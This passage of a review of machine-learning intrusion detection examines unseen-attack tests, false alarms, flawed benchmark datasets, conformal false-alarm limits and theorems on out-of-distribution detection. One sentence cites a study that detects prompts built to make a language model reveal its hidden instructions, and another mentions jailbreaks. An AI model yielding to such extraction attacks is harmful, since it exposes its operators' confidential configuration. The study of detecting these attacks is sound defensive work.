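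Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows had inconsistent values, such as a bytes-per-second figure that no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. The gap remained when Zaro repeated the experiment with these values corrected, but even the corrected flows might not correspond to any real sequence of packets. Zaro also kept the neural networks fairly small and did not test training methods designed to improve either kind of performance, so larger or better-trained detectors might narrow the gap.

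When labelled families are available, researchers have little practical reason to use altered attacks in place of new ones. The five runs of Zaro's main experiment took 76 minutes in total on one rented graphics processor.

### Unseen attacks on a gas pipeline

Industrial networks should be easier to protect than office networks, because their machines exchange similar messages at regular intervals. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested three published detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network, which reads packets in sequence. The test traffic came from a gas pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve, and included 35 types of attack in seven categories. All three detectors trained on both attacks and harmless traffic.

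The detectors sometimes missed almost all attacks in a category that was left out of training. The random forest caught 97.8% of commands with malicious parameters when its training data included such commands, and 2.2% when it didn't. The neural network's detection rate for another kind of malicious command fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The random forest's 2.2% is below the range of 3.2% to 14.7% that the paper's abstract gives for some unseen types.

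The exception was attacks with malicious function codes, nearly all of which the random forest and the neural network caught without training on that category. Function codes tell a device what operation to perform, and these attacks used codes that never appear in normal operation. Some reconnaissance attacks, which were still in the training data, also used such codes, so the detectors had probably learned from them that unfamiliar codes are suspicious.

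Kus and colleagues also trained detectors on a single attack category at a time to check how much training on one category helps to detect another. Two of the categories involve false sensor readings, one simple and one more complex. A random forest trained only on the simple kind caught 55.0% of the complex kind, and one trained on every category except the complex kind caught 55.8%. The other five categories added less than one percentage point, so the detector had not learned a general idea of what an attack looks like.

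People can also misjudge which attacks are similar. The data set describes three attacks identically, as random false pressure readings. Two of them send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly sends plausible ones, such as 7.52. Detectors trained on the impossible values missed many of the plausible ones. A random forest trained on the plausible values did better, catching many attacks with impossible ones. A held-out family can therefore be easy or hard to detect depending on which attacks remain in the training data, regardless of how the attacks are labelled.

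### More detections at the price of more false alarms

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 47 algorithms and 11 public data sets. They removed one attack category at a time from the training data, which produced 58 incomplete training sets. XGBoost caught 38% of the unseen attacks on average, close to Zaro's result, while the anomaly detectors caught between 50% and 65%. The best combined many copies of FastABOD, which measures how isolated a point is by the angles between it and its neighbours.

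This seems to contradict Zaro, whose anomaly detectors caught 5–11% and did worse than every classifier on average. The likeliest explanation is that Zoppi and colleagues did not fix a false positive rate. They chose each algorithm's settings to maximise a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms, and in most of their data sets attacks made up more than a tenth of the data. With so many attacks, a detector can improve its score by raising more alarms. The FastABOD combination made about 9 mistakes in every 100 decisions, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, while XGBoost made about 5. The combination became the better choice overall once unseen attacks exceeded about 10% of the test data, but they would normally be far rarer on a real network.

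Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, left three attack types out of the original CIC-IDS2017 data and compared two neural networks with two anomaly detectors, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor flags flows that have fewer close neighbours than the flows around them. The results table gives it a recall of 83.7%, but this is the share of harmless flows it correctly left alone. According to the paper's own counts, the local outlier factor caught 5,043 of 13,261 attack flows, or 38%.

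In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) tested six methods of out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. They trained a neural network on harmless traffic and three types of attack, then measured how often each method flagged other attacks as unfamiliar. They also tried combining methods, raising an alarm if at least one method flagged the input.

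The table puts the detection rates beside the false positive rates. The studies used different attacks, so small differences mean little.

| Detector | False positive rate | Unseen attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple neural network (Xu and Liu) | 0.25% | 17.5% |
| Autoencoder (Zaro) | 1% | 4.6% |
| Isolation forest (Zaro) | 1% | 10.5% |
| Best single method (Corsini and Yang) | about 5% | 57–84% |
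| One-class support vector machine (Xu and Liu) | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Local outlier factor (Xu and Liu) | 16.3% | 38.0% |
| Three methods combined (Corsini and Yang) | up to about 18% | 92–97% |
| Twelve detectors combined (Corsini and Yang) | up to 36% | 93–99% |

The near-perfect rates at the bottom come with many false alarms. The twelve detectors are the six methods, each applied to two versions of the neural network. If each flagged 5% of harmless flows independently of the others, at least one would flag 46% of them, so a rate of 36% is not surprising. The combination of three is clearly better, because it halves the false alarms and detects at most a few percentage points fewer attacks. On a busy network, the remaining false alarms would still overwhelm the analysts.

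Corsini and Yang's detection rates also make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. Some of the test attacks came from a different network, where the detectors also flagged more than 70% of harmless traffic. And the test excluded infiltration attacks because neither the neural network nor the out-of-distribution methods recognised them well.

### The same test on other data

The alarm budget can't explain every difference, because results also change with the data at a fixed false positive rate. Zaro repeated the held-out-family test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later collection with the same six families, using three of the classifiers and three random seeds. The averages were higher for all of them:

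| Detector | 2017 data | 2018 data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% | 28.5% |

Password guessing accounts for much of XGBoost's improvement. The detector caught 4.2% of these attacks in the 2017 data and all of them in the 2018 data, without having trained on password guessing for either test. Zaro does not explain the difference. Port scans and web attacks remained difficult, with detection rates of 17.9% and 14.5%. The gap between altered attacks and new families appeared in both data sets, for every detector and seed.

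### New variants or new families?

Some studies with excellent results tested new variants of a known attack family. The clearest case is *KNOWML* (Guo, Meroño Penuela and colleagues, 2025). It used a language model to list the options documented for attack tools in 7,853 public code repositories, such as changing the packet size or splitting packets. It then derived 214 features from this list for a detector to measure. The detector still trained only on harmless traffic.

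The new features made a large difference. In the Nkiller2 attack, the attacker claims to be temporarily unable to receive data, so the server keeps the connection open and waits. Detectors that don't measure how much data a client says it can receive have little chance of noticing this attack. On eight attacks that don't depend on high traffic volume, average F1 scores were between 92% and 94% with the new features and at most 22% with three older feature sets. Guo and colleagues kept the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, a tenth of Zaro's limit.

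High detection with few false alarms is therefore possible, at least for variants. But all 28 attacks in the study belong to three families, and the features came from tools for those same families. The study also used half of the attacks to choose the detectors' settings. On one network, F1 for password guessing ranged from 22% to 96%, depending on which model used the features. The study shows that knowledge of an attack family helps detectors catch new variants of it, but it does not test a family that nobody had studied.

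The word "family" can also make a test sound harder than it is. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a held-out-family test for attacks that trick a language model into revealing its hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, the four families are four ways of writing prompts for the same purpose, and the detector was trained on the other three each time. *Jev-IDS* (2026) similarly counts 300 of its 1,126 test attacks as novel because their specific types are missing from the training data, although their broad categories are included.

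But variants aren't always easy to catch. Two of the three attack types that Xu and Liu left out of training were slow denial-of-service attacks, which occupy a server by sending requests very slowly. The training data included faster denial-of-service attacks, but the simple neural network caught only 37% of one slow type and 3% of the other. It caught none of the third type, botnet traffic. A variant can work on the same principle as a known attack and still produce very different measurements, which is another reason not to rely on tests with small numerical alterations.

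*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviewed documented incidents from 20 years and found that they relied on undisclosed vulnerabilities rather than new kinds of behaviour. This supports the old belief that most new attacks resemble known ones, and suggests that held-out families may be harder to detect than the attacks defenders usually face. An attacker who breaks in through an unknown flaw might still scan the network or contact a remote server in a familiar way, and a detector could catch that later step.

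But the break-in itself may leave no unusual behaviour to detect, so *Zero Day Attacks* warns that behaviour-based detectors may look better against zero-day attacks than they are. Testing a detector on an attack family left out of its training data can't show whether this is true, because it withholds a kind of behaviour rather than a vulnerability. Holm's test, in which old Snort rules detected 17% of the new attacks, is closer to the situation the review describes.

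## Why do good test results fail on real networks?

Attacks are far rarer on real networks than in test data, so even an accurate detector can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Detectors also learn details specific to the traffic they train on, such as the time of an attack or the size of one web page, which don't carry over to other networks.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) anticipated much of this in *Outside the Closed World*. Researchers had studied anomaly detection for more than twenty years by then, yet few organisations used it. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as recommending products, where a system looks for more of what it has already seen, and that finding attacks is different because an anomaly detector has to recognise activity that is new to it.

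Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may expose a company's customer records. Normal traffic also varies so much, even within one network, that unusual activity is often harmless. Zaro's anomaly detectors are evidence of this, since they missed most attacks when limited to a false positive rate of 1%.

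Alarms are also hard to interpret, because the analyst still has to work out whether the unusual flow breaks any rule the organisation cares about. Language models can now add an explanation to an alarm, but they raise many false alarms, which suggests that the explanations are often wrong.

Sommer and Paxson's last two points are about data and opponents. Real traffic contains private communications, so organisations rarely publish it, and most researchers use the same few simulated recordings. Others later found errors in those recordings, which strongly supports the point about data. The evidence about opponents is more mixed. An attacker can adapt to a detector, but Zaro's detectors still caught most attacks after small alterations.

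### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a network carries a million sessions a day and 20 of them are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst who opens an alarm therefore has a 0.18% chance of finding an attack. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of sessions that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. Lowering F makes a large difference:

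| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate barely helps, because a detector that caught all 20 attacks with a 1% false positive rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare an event is. Axelsson (2000) illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

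Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms would be true. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% would be true. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he used studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

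The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic if an attack leaves several records, because one alarm may be enough to start an investigation. A detector with an independent 50% chance of catching each of ten records would catch at least one 99.9% of the time, so it could use a stricter threshold. But records of the same attack tend to resemble each other, so a detector that misses one will often miss the rest.

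The problem usually doesn't show up in test data because they contain so many attacks. In the original CIC-IDS2017 data, about one flow in five is an attack. On that data, 96% of the example detector's alarms would be true, compared with 0.18% on the network with 20 attacks in a million sessions. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore a poor guide to performance on a real network unless the test has a realistic share of attacks. The same is true of F1 scores, which depend on precision.

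The share of attacks in the test data can even change which network looks harder to protect. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on data from one industrial network and tested them on two others. They ran each test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, then with the natural proportions, and the network that seemed harder in one version could seem easier in the other. Even the "natural" test sets contained 7.3% and 10.6% attacks, thousands of times the share in Axelsson's example.

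### Errors in the recordings

CIC-IDS2017 is a simulated recording of five days on a small network. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the raw traffic and found errors in how the dataset's creators had turned packets into flows. To close a connection, each of the two computers normally sends a "FIN" packet. The dataset's software ended the flow at the first FIN packet and recorded the leftover packets as a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

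The labels were also flawed because the creators had labelled flows by address and time. Any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as part of it, even if it carried no data. In the botnet simulation, the controller rejected about two-thirds of connections from infected machines. A random forest trained on these flows learned to recognise the packets that reset a failed connection, and it caught only 45% of botnet flows.

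Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data. The random forest then detected 99% of botnet flows. Its average scores over all classes were 0.99 both before and after the correction, because a few large classes dominate the average. Even the improved result may depend on a quirk of the recording, since the absence of reset packets had become an important sign of a botnet in the corrected data.

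Relabelling can't fix traffic that was generated incorrectly. One denial-of-service tool was meant to keep the server's connections open, but because of a mistake it instructed the server to close them, so the attack didn't work as intended. Other attack classes were tiny after the correction. Only 27 of the 652 flows originally labelled as cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, remained.

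Other researchers made further corrections. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes a 2022 version that fixed mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) covers errors in both CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists improved versions of both, including another called LYCOS-IDS2017. At least five versions of the 2017 data now exist, so two studies that name CIC-IDS2017 may have used quite different data.

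Few users of the data noticed these problems. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that relied on seven popular datasets. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and only a few showed signs that anyone had looked at the raw traffic.

### Test data that repeat the training data

An automated attack tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Engelen and colleagues' version of CIC-IDS2017 contains 159,023 port-scan flows. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected version, and 7,695 port scans remained. If researchers split such data at random, copies of the same flow end up in both the training and the test set, and a detector can score well by memorising them.

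In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) measured how much results depend on the way data is split into training and test sets. With a random split of the original CIC-IDS2017 data, a random forest had an F1 score of 0.997. Campos then trained detectors on all attack campaigns except one and tested them on the campaign left out, so that no campaign had flows in both the training and test sets. The best F1 score fell to 0.596.

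Leakage between training and test data explains only part of the fall in performance. The campaign left out of training often used a different tool from the others, which made the task legitimately harder. Faults in the data also lowered the score, since the same test on a corrected version gave an F1 of 0.949. Simpler models did better on the corrected data. XGBoost caught 91.2% of attacks with trees at most three splits deep, but 76.7% with trees up to ten splits deep, probably because deeper trees learned more details of particular campaigns.

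Even when the attacks in a simulation aren't exact copies, they can be so uniform that almost any detector finds them. Flood and colleagues looked at LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks from 100 input values. All such attacks in CIC-IDS2017 requested the same web page, and 97% of the reply sizes were within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No harmless flow had a reply of that size. A random forest with just three features, the two size totals and the duration, matched LUCID's accuracy of 99.7%. LUCID may still be better on varied traffic, but this test couldn't show it.

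The same uniformity can undermine a test on unseen attacks. Flood and colleagues found that many flows labelled "exploits", "shellcode" and "reconnaissance" in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, looked identical. A researcher who leaves one of these classes out of training may therefore still train on much the same traffic. One published method for adapting detectors to a rarely seen attack class was 88.0% accurate on the original data, against 84.8% for an ordinary neural network trained for longer. After Flood and colleagues removed the overlapping flows and some suspiciously informative features, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate, at 84.4% against 83.5%.

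They also re-examined CADE, a method for recognising inputs unlike its training data. Its creators had tested it on unseen attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but had left the time of each flow among the features. Each attack in the recording took place within a short period, so the time alone could give it away. These are the F1 scores for the three unseen attacks:

| Unseen attack | Original data, with times | Original data, without times | Corrected data, without times |
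|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Flood and colleagues describe the results as severely degraded in every version except the original. That is true for password guessing, but CADE did just as well on the other two attacks once the data were correct, even without the times. A fault in a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method fails.

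### Labels made by the detector's own rule

A test can also be circular. Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, report 99.07% accuracy on unseen data and a zero-day detection rate of 93.94%. Their method collects unusual flows from two public datasets, then compares flows from one dataset with flows from the other using a Siamese network, which processes two inputs in the same way and measures the distance between the results. The method labels flows at or above the 80th percentile of distance "zero-day". The researchers trained their detector on the unusual flows and scored it against these labels.

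A cut-off at the 80th percentile labels about a fifth of the flows "zero-day" even if none of them is a new attack. In one set of about 10,000 supposedly rare flows, 57% were TCP floods, a familiar kind of denial-of-service attack. The high detection rate therefore shows mainly that the detector learned to reproduce the labelling rule, which doesn't mean it can find new attacks.

The paper's figures give little reason to trust the rule. The best of three distance measures had an AUROC of 0.505, barely better than chance. Hossain, Turja and colleagues attribute this to the high ratio of attacks to harmless flows, but AUROC doesn't depend on that ratio. The autoencoder that selected unusual flows from one of the datasets also flagged 35% of that dataset's harmless traffic.

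A meaningful test needs labels from a source other than the detector, such as a log of launched attacks. Researchers still have to check that each flow labelled as an attack contains one, as the errors in CIC-IDS2017 show.

### Tests on another network

Training on one dataset and testing on another avoids duplicates shared between the training and test data, and shows whether what a detector learned carries over to new data. Campos trained detectors on the original CIC-IDS2017 data and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which uses similar attacks. XGBoost kept a precision of 0.996 but detected only 23.5% of the attacks. The random forest detected 68.3%, with a precision of 0.897.

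The precision figures look reassuring because 58% of the test flows were attacks. Campos's counts imply a false positive rate of about 0.13% for XGBoost and 11% for the random forest. On a network with 20 attacks in a million sessions, XGBoost would catch about five attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms. The random forest would catch about 14 attacks but raise more than 100,000 false alarms.

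Results also depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. When Campos trained XGBoost on the 2018 data and tested it on the 2017 data, recall was 0.295 and precision was 0.256. Campos used the uncorrected versions of both datasets, so errors in the recordings may account for part of the decline.

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. A random forest was 95.1% and 99.8% accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 38.1% and 39.5% accurate when trained on one and tested on the other. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the two datasets share only seven features and the same-dataset tests used more.

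Logistic regression, a simpler method, was more accurate in one direction, with 77.8% on TON_IoT, but its scores imply that it flagged almost every flow. About 78% of the flows were attacks, so a detector that flagged every flow would have had about the same accuracy.

Removing an obvious shortcut doesn't always solve the problem. A port number shows which service a connection uses, and detectors can learn that attacks in one recording happen to use particular ports. Hakim and colleagues therefore replaced port numbers with four broad categories, but the two best models then relied on the categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in one test network's, and 435 times as common as in the other's.

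### Changes over time

The test from 2017 to 2018 data also spans a year, but it can't isolate the effect of time because the networks differed too. The 2017 network had 14 machines, while the 2018 one had about 500 and ran in Amazon's cloud. Neither recording is long enough to show gradual change by itself. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days, and most kinds of attack occurred on only one of those days.

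Zaro's comparison of earlier and later traffic isolates the effect of time better, but it spans only hours. The false positive rate rose by about half a percentage point, which would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million harmless flows a day. Over months, new software and services would probably change the traffic more.

Regular retraining might help, but Campos points out that it requires newly labelled data. An organisation may have no labelled attacks from its own network, and its unlabelled traffic may contain attacks. Hakim and colleagues trained models further on small labelled samples from one of their test networks, but how much this helped varied considerably between models.

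### Detectors that work in practice

Some learned detectors work in daily use. Email providers use them to filter spam, although spammers keep changing their messages, and banks use them to stop suspicious card payments. These systems have a narrow task, and customers steadily supply labels when they report spam or dispute a payment. Mistakes are also relatively easy to correct, since a customer can look in the spam folder or confirm a payment by phone.

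Signature tools such as Snort and Suricata remain common in intrusion detection. Their tasks are narrow because each rule describes a particular kind of activity, and analysts can see which rule triggered an alarm. A Stanford lecture that cites Sommer and Paxson recommends a similar approach for learned detectors: limiting what the system tries to find, preferring to classify known activity over searching for anything unusual, and giving analysts information that helps them check alarms quickly.

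Campos's results partly support a narrow scope. On the 2018 data, a model trained to identify every type of attack recognised only 0.2% of distributed denial-of-service flows, while one trained to detect only that type caught 68.4%. But about half of the specialised model's alarms were for other traffic, even though more than a quarter of the test flows were denial-of-service attacks of this type. On a real network, where these flows are usually rarer, the share of false alarms would be much higher.

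Features that follow from how an attack works should carry over to other networks better than features specific to one recording. The Stanford lecture suggests using machine learning to discover such features and then building a conventional detector around them. Engelen and colleagues found a good candidate, the time between packets, for a slow denial-of-service attack that sends a web request in fragments with pauses in between. Their random forest began to use this feature after they corrected the data, and a human analyst would also check it.

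## Can detection of unknown attacks be guaranteed?

A defender can guarantee a limit on false alarms without having seen any attacks, provided that future harmless activity resembles past harmless activity. But no method can guarantee to catch unknown attacks unless the defender assumes something about them, and an attacker may be able to violate that assumption.

### Limiting false alarms

Suppose a defender sets aside 99 harmless events that the detector did not train on, scores them, and then scores a new event. If the new event is also harmless, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking highest. A detector that raises an alarm only when a new event scores higher than all 99 therefore has a false positive rate of 1%.

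The 99 events are a calibration set. With n calibration scores, the conformal p-value of a new score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

A detector that raises an alarm whenever the conformal p-value is at most t has a false positive rate of at most t. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that this bound holds for any scoring method, even one that nobody understands, because it depends only on the ranks of the scores. Random scores would satisfy it too, but the detector would then flag attacks no more often than harmless events.

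With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new event scores higher than all of them. The detector therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration scores to raise an alarm at a level of 0.01%.

The derivation assumes the calibration events and the new event are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This assumption holds if they all come independently from the same source. It fails under distribution shift, which is probably why Zaro's detectors exceeded their intended false positive rate on later traffic. It can also fail when harmless events come in bursts. If a new backup job produces a thousand similar flows and the calibration set contains none like them, the detector may flag all thousand.

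Even with exchangeable events, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, as Bates and colleagues explain, the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is (n + 1)t rounded down. With 9,999 calibration scores (n) and a target rate of 0.01% (t), k is 1, and there is a 14% chance that the true rate is more than double the target. With 99,999 scores, that chance falls to about 0.5%. An excess doesn't average out over time, because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence in detail.

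Bates and colleagues also give corrected p-values that are valid at every alarm level at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The correction makes the detector less likely to raise an alarm. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%. Reaching 0.01% would take about 46,000 scores instead of 9,999.

The calibration set also has to be free of attacks. Hidden attacks usually have high scores, so they tend to make the p-values too large, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). This keeps false alarms below the limit but makes similar attacks harder to detect. Suppose ten attack flows have the ten highest of 9,999 calibration scores. Another flow from the same attack must outscore all ten to raise an alarm at the 0.01% level, and it has only a one-in-eleven chance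 of doing so. Planted events with unusually low scores have the opposite effect. If they made up half of the calibration set, the false positive rate would roughly double, which might help an attacker who wants to overwhelm the analysts.

Analysts may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the false positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected value of this share at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of m events from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k events. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds even though the p-values are computed from the same calibration set. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, keep this kind of guarantee while adapting the scores to whatever separates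 unusual events from typical ones in the data.

Rare attacks are still hard to detect with this procedure. On a network with 20 attacks in a million sessions, the false positive rate has to be about 0.002% for half of the alarms to be true. Reaching that rate takes about 50,000 calibration scores, and the attacks have to score higher than nearly all of them. If they don't, the procedure raises few alarms or none, which still satisfies the guarantee.

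None of these limits depends on what the attacks are like. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of alarms that are false, even when every outlier comes from a different, arbitrary source. Related tests look for a change in a whole stream of events, such as the arrival of jailbreaks from a new source. Switching methods can't break a limit on false alarms, but it may let an attacker escape detection.

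### The same data with different attacks

A detector trained only on harmless data learns the same thing whatever the attacks turn out to be. Suppose it accepts 99% of harmless events and flags the rest. It could detect every attack, or it could miss every attack because each one has the same measurements as some event it accepts. The harmless data would be identical in both cases, so the defender cannot determine from them which detection rate to expect.

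*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter. The second world is realistic for some attacks, such as the careful use of a stolen password.

Assuming that attacks never look exactly like harmless events might avoid this problem. Mathematically, this means the two have disjoint supports, where the support of a source is roughly the set of values it can produce. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether this assumption is enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough harmless training data, gets as close as one likes to the best available detector, whichever harmless source and attacks it faces.

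Fang and colleagues first prove that detection is not learnable if any overlap is possible. They then show that it can be unlearnable even without overlap. One of their theorems covers families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity that counts the most points a family can label in every possible way. Typical neural networks have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification, this normally ensures that a model can learn from enough examples, but it doesn't make detection learnable if the detectors can accept infinitely many different inputs. Similar results hold when AUROC is the measure of success, so removing the fixed alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem.

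For standard fully connected networks, ruling out overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A flow record has finitely many possible values, but too many for this to help much in practice. Even with only ten values for each of 82 features, there are 10⁸² combinations.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a stronger result. Disjoint supports are still not enough to guarantee detection, even when detectors can be of any complexity and the algorithm can use as much data as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance.

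A simplified version of their proof uses a single measurement. In the first case, harmless events take any value between 0 and 1. In the second, they never fall in one tiny interval, and every attack has the same value inside that interval. If the interval is small enough, the training data will almost certainly look the same in both cases. A detector that accepts values in the interval misses every attack in the second case. Since the interval could be anywhere, a detector sure to catch these attacks would have to reject nearly everything between its training examples, and would then flag most harmless events in the first case.

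Suppose a share α of events are attacks, and missed attacks and false alarms both count as errors. For every detection method, there is some case in which the expected error rate is at least α(1 − α). If 1% of events are attacks, this bound is 0.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%, so no method can guarantee an error rate much lower than that.

### Keeping a minimum distance

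Detection can be guaranteed if every attack is more than a known distance τ from every event the harmless source can produce. The detector accepts anything within τ of a harmless training example and flags everything else. It can't miss an attack, even after very little training, because no attack is within τ of a harmless event. It will raise many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as the training examples cover more of the harmless activity.

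How much data this takes depends on how widely harmless events are spread. If no two are more than a distance R apart, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into at most M = (2R√d/τ)^d small cubes, where d is the number of features. A training example in a cube makes the detector accept the whole cube, so the training data only need to reach the cubes that contain most harmless activity. For a false positive rate of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it is enough to have

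N = (M/ε) ln(M/ε)

examples. If R is ten times τ and ε is 1%, this comes to about 900,000 examples for two features and 5 × 10²¹ for ten. The formula allows for harmless events that fill the whole space, so real traffic, which probably occupies a small part of it, may need far fewer. If harmless events have no known limit R, the method still works eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how much data will be enough.

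It is plausible to assume a minimum distance between normal activity and some attacks, such as the gas pipeline commands with unfamiliar function codes, if the detector treats codes as categories. The assumption is poor for attacks that imitate normal use. Attackers can also make their attacks more similar to harmless activity, and altered inputs to a classifier are so close to ordinary ones that detecting them is closely tied to classifying them correctly.

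Garov and Chaudhuri show that other assumptions can replace the minimum distance. If harmless events and attacks have disjoint supports, and the density of attacks changes no faster than a known rate, few attacks can lie close to a harmless event. The detector can then accept small regions around its training examples and miss few attacks. A similar limit on the density of harmless events also works. But an attacker who sends the same malicious request repeatedly creates a spike in the density of attacks, so the assumption about attack density may not hold.

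The theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this is one reason detectors do better in practice. When researchers test a detector on two collections of photographs, nobody has chosen the second collection to defeat it. Good results on such tests are less reassuring for intrusion detection, because attackers look for the cases a detector handles worst. Attackers rarely know a detector perfectly, so it may do better against them than in the worst case, but it would do worse than its average over randomly chosen attacks.

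Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, but their positive results show what a narrower guarantee would require. If there are only finitely many possible harmless sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can come close to the best possible result against every attack source that might accompany it. A defender who protects one industrial protocol may be able to argue that such a detector exists. This is much harder to argue for a general office network, where almost any action might be harmless or malicious depending on who does it.

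### Does low probability mark an attack?

Many anomaly detectors seem to avoid assumptions about attacks by flagging whatever is improbable. For continuous measurements, this usually means flagging events with low probability density. For example, some detectors flag events whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold, and for normally distributed data a greater distance means a lower density.

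The trouble is that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the density of harmless sessions is 0.1 per second at a duration of 1 second and 0.002 per second at 100 seconds. The longer session looks 50 times less normal. Analysts often replace durations with their logarithms, which squeezes long durations together. If f is the new encoding, the density changes according to

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

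For the natural logarithm, f′(x) is 1/x, so the new densities are 0.1 and 0.2. The longer session now looks twice as normal as the shorter one, even though neither session has changed and taking the logarithm loses no information.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a sound method with unlimited data should classify an event the same way whichever encoding is used, since the encoding doesn't change whether the event is an anomaly. Rules that flag low-density events don't meet this requirement. For example, replacing every duration with its percentile among harmless sessions makes the density the same everywhere, so no session looks improbable. They prove that a suitable encoding can produce practically any ranking of events by density. With at least two features, an encoding can swap the densities of one harmless event and one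 anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The problem can arise without anybody choosing a strange encoding. In one of the paper's examples, nearly all pixels in an image are random shades close to black, and a few are white. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but the dark ones are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space, so both have the same density. A density rule flags neither group but does flag a third, in one particular dark grey, which a person would hardly notice beside the white pixels. A rule that flags densities unusually far from the average in either direction makes the same mistake.

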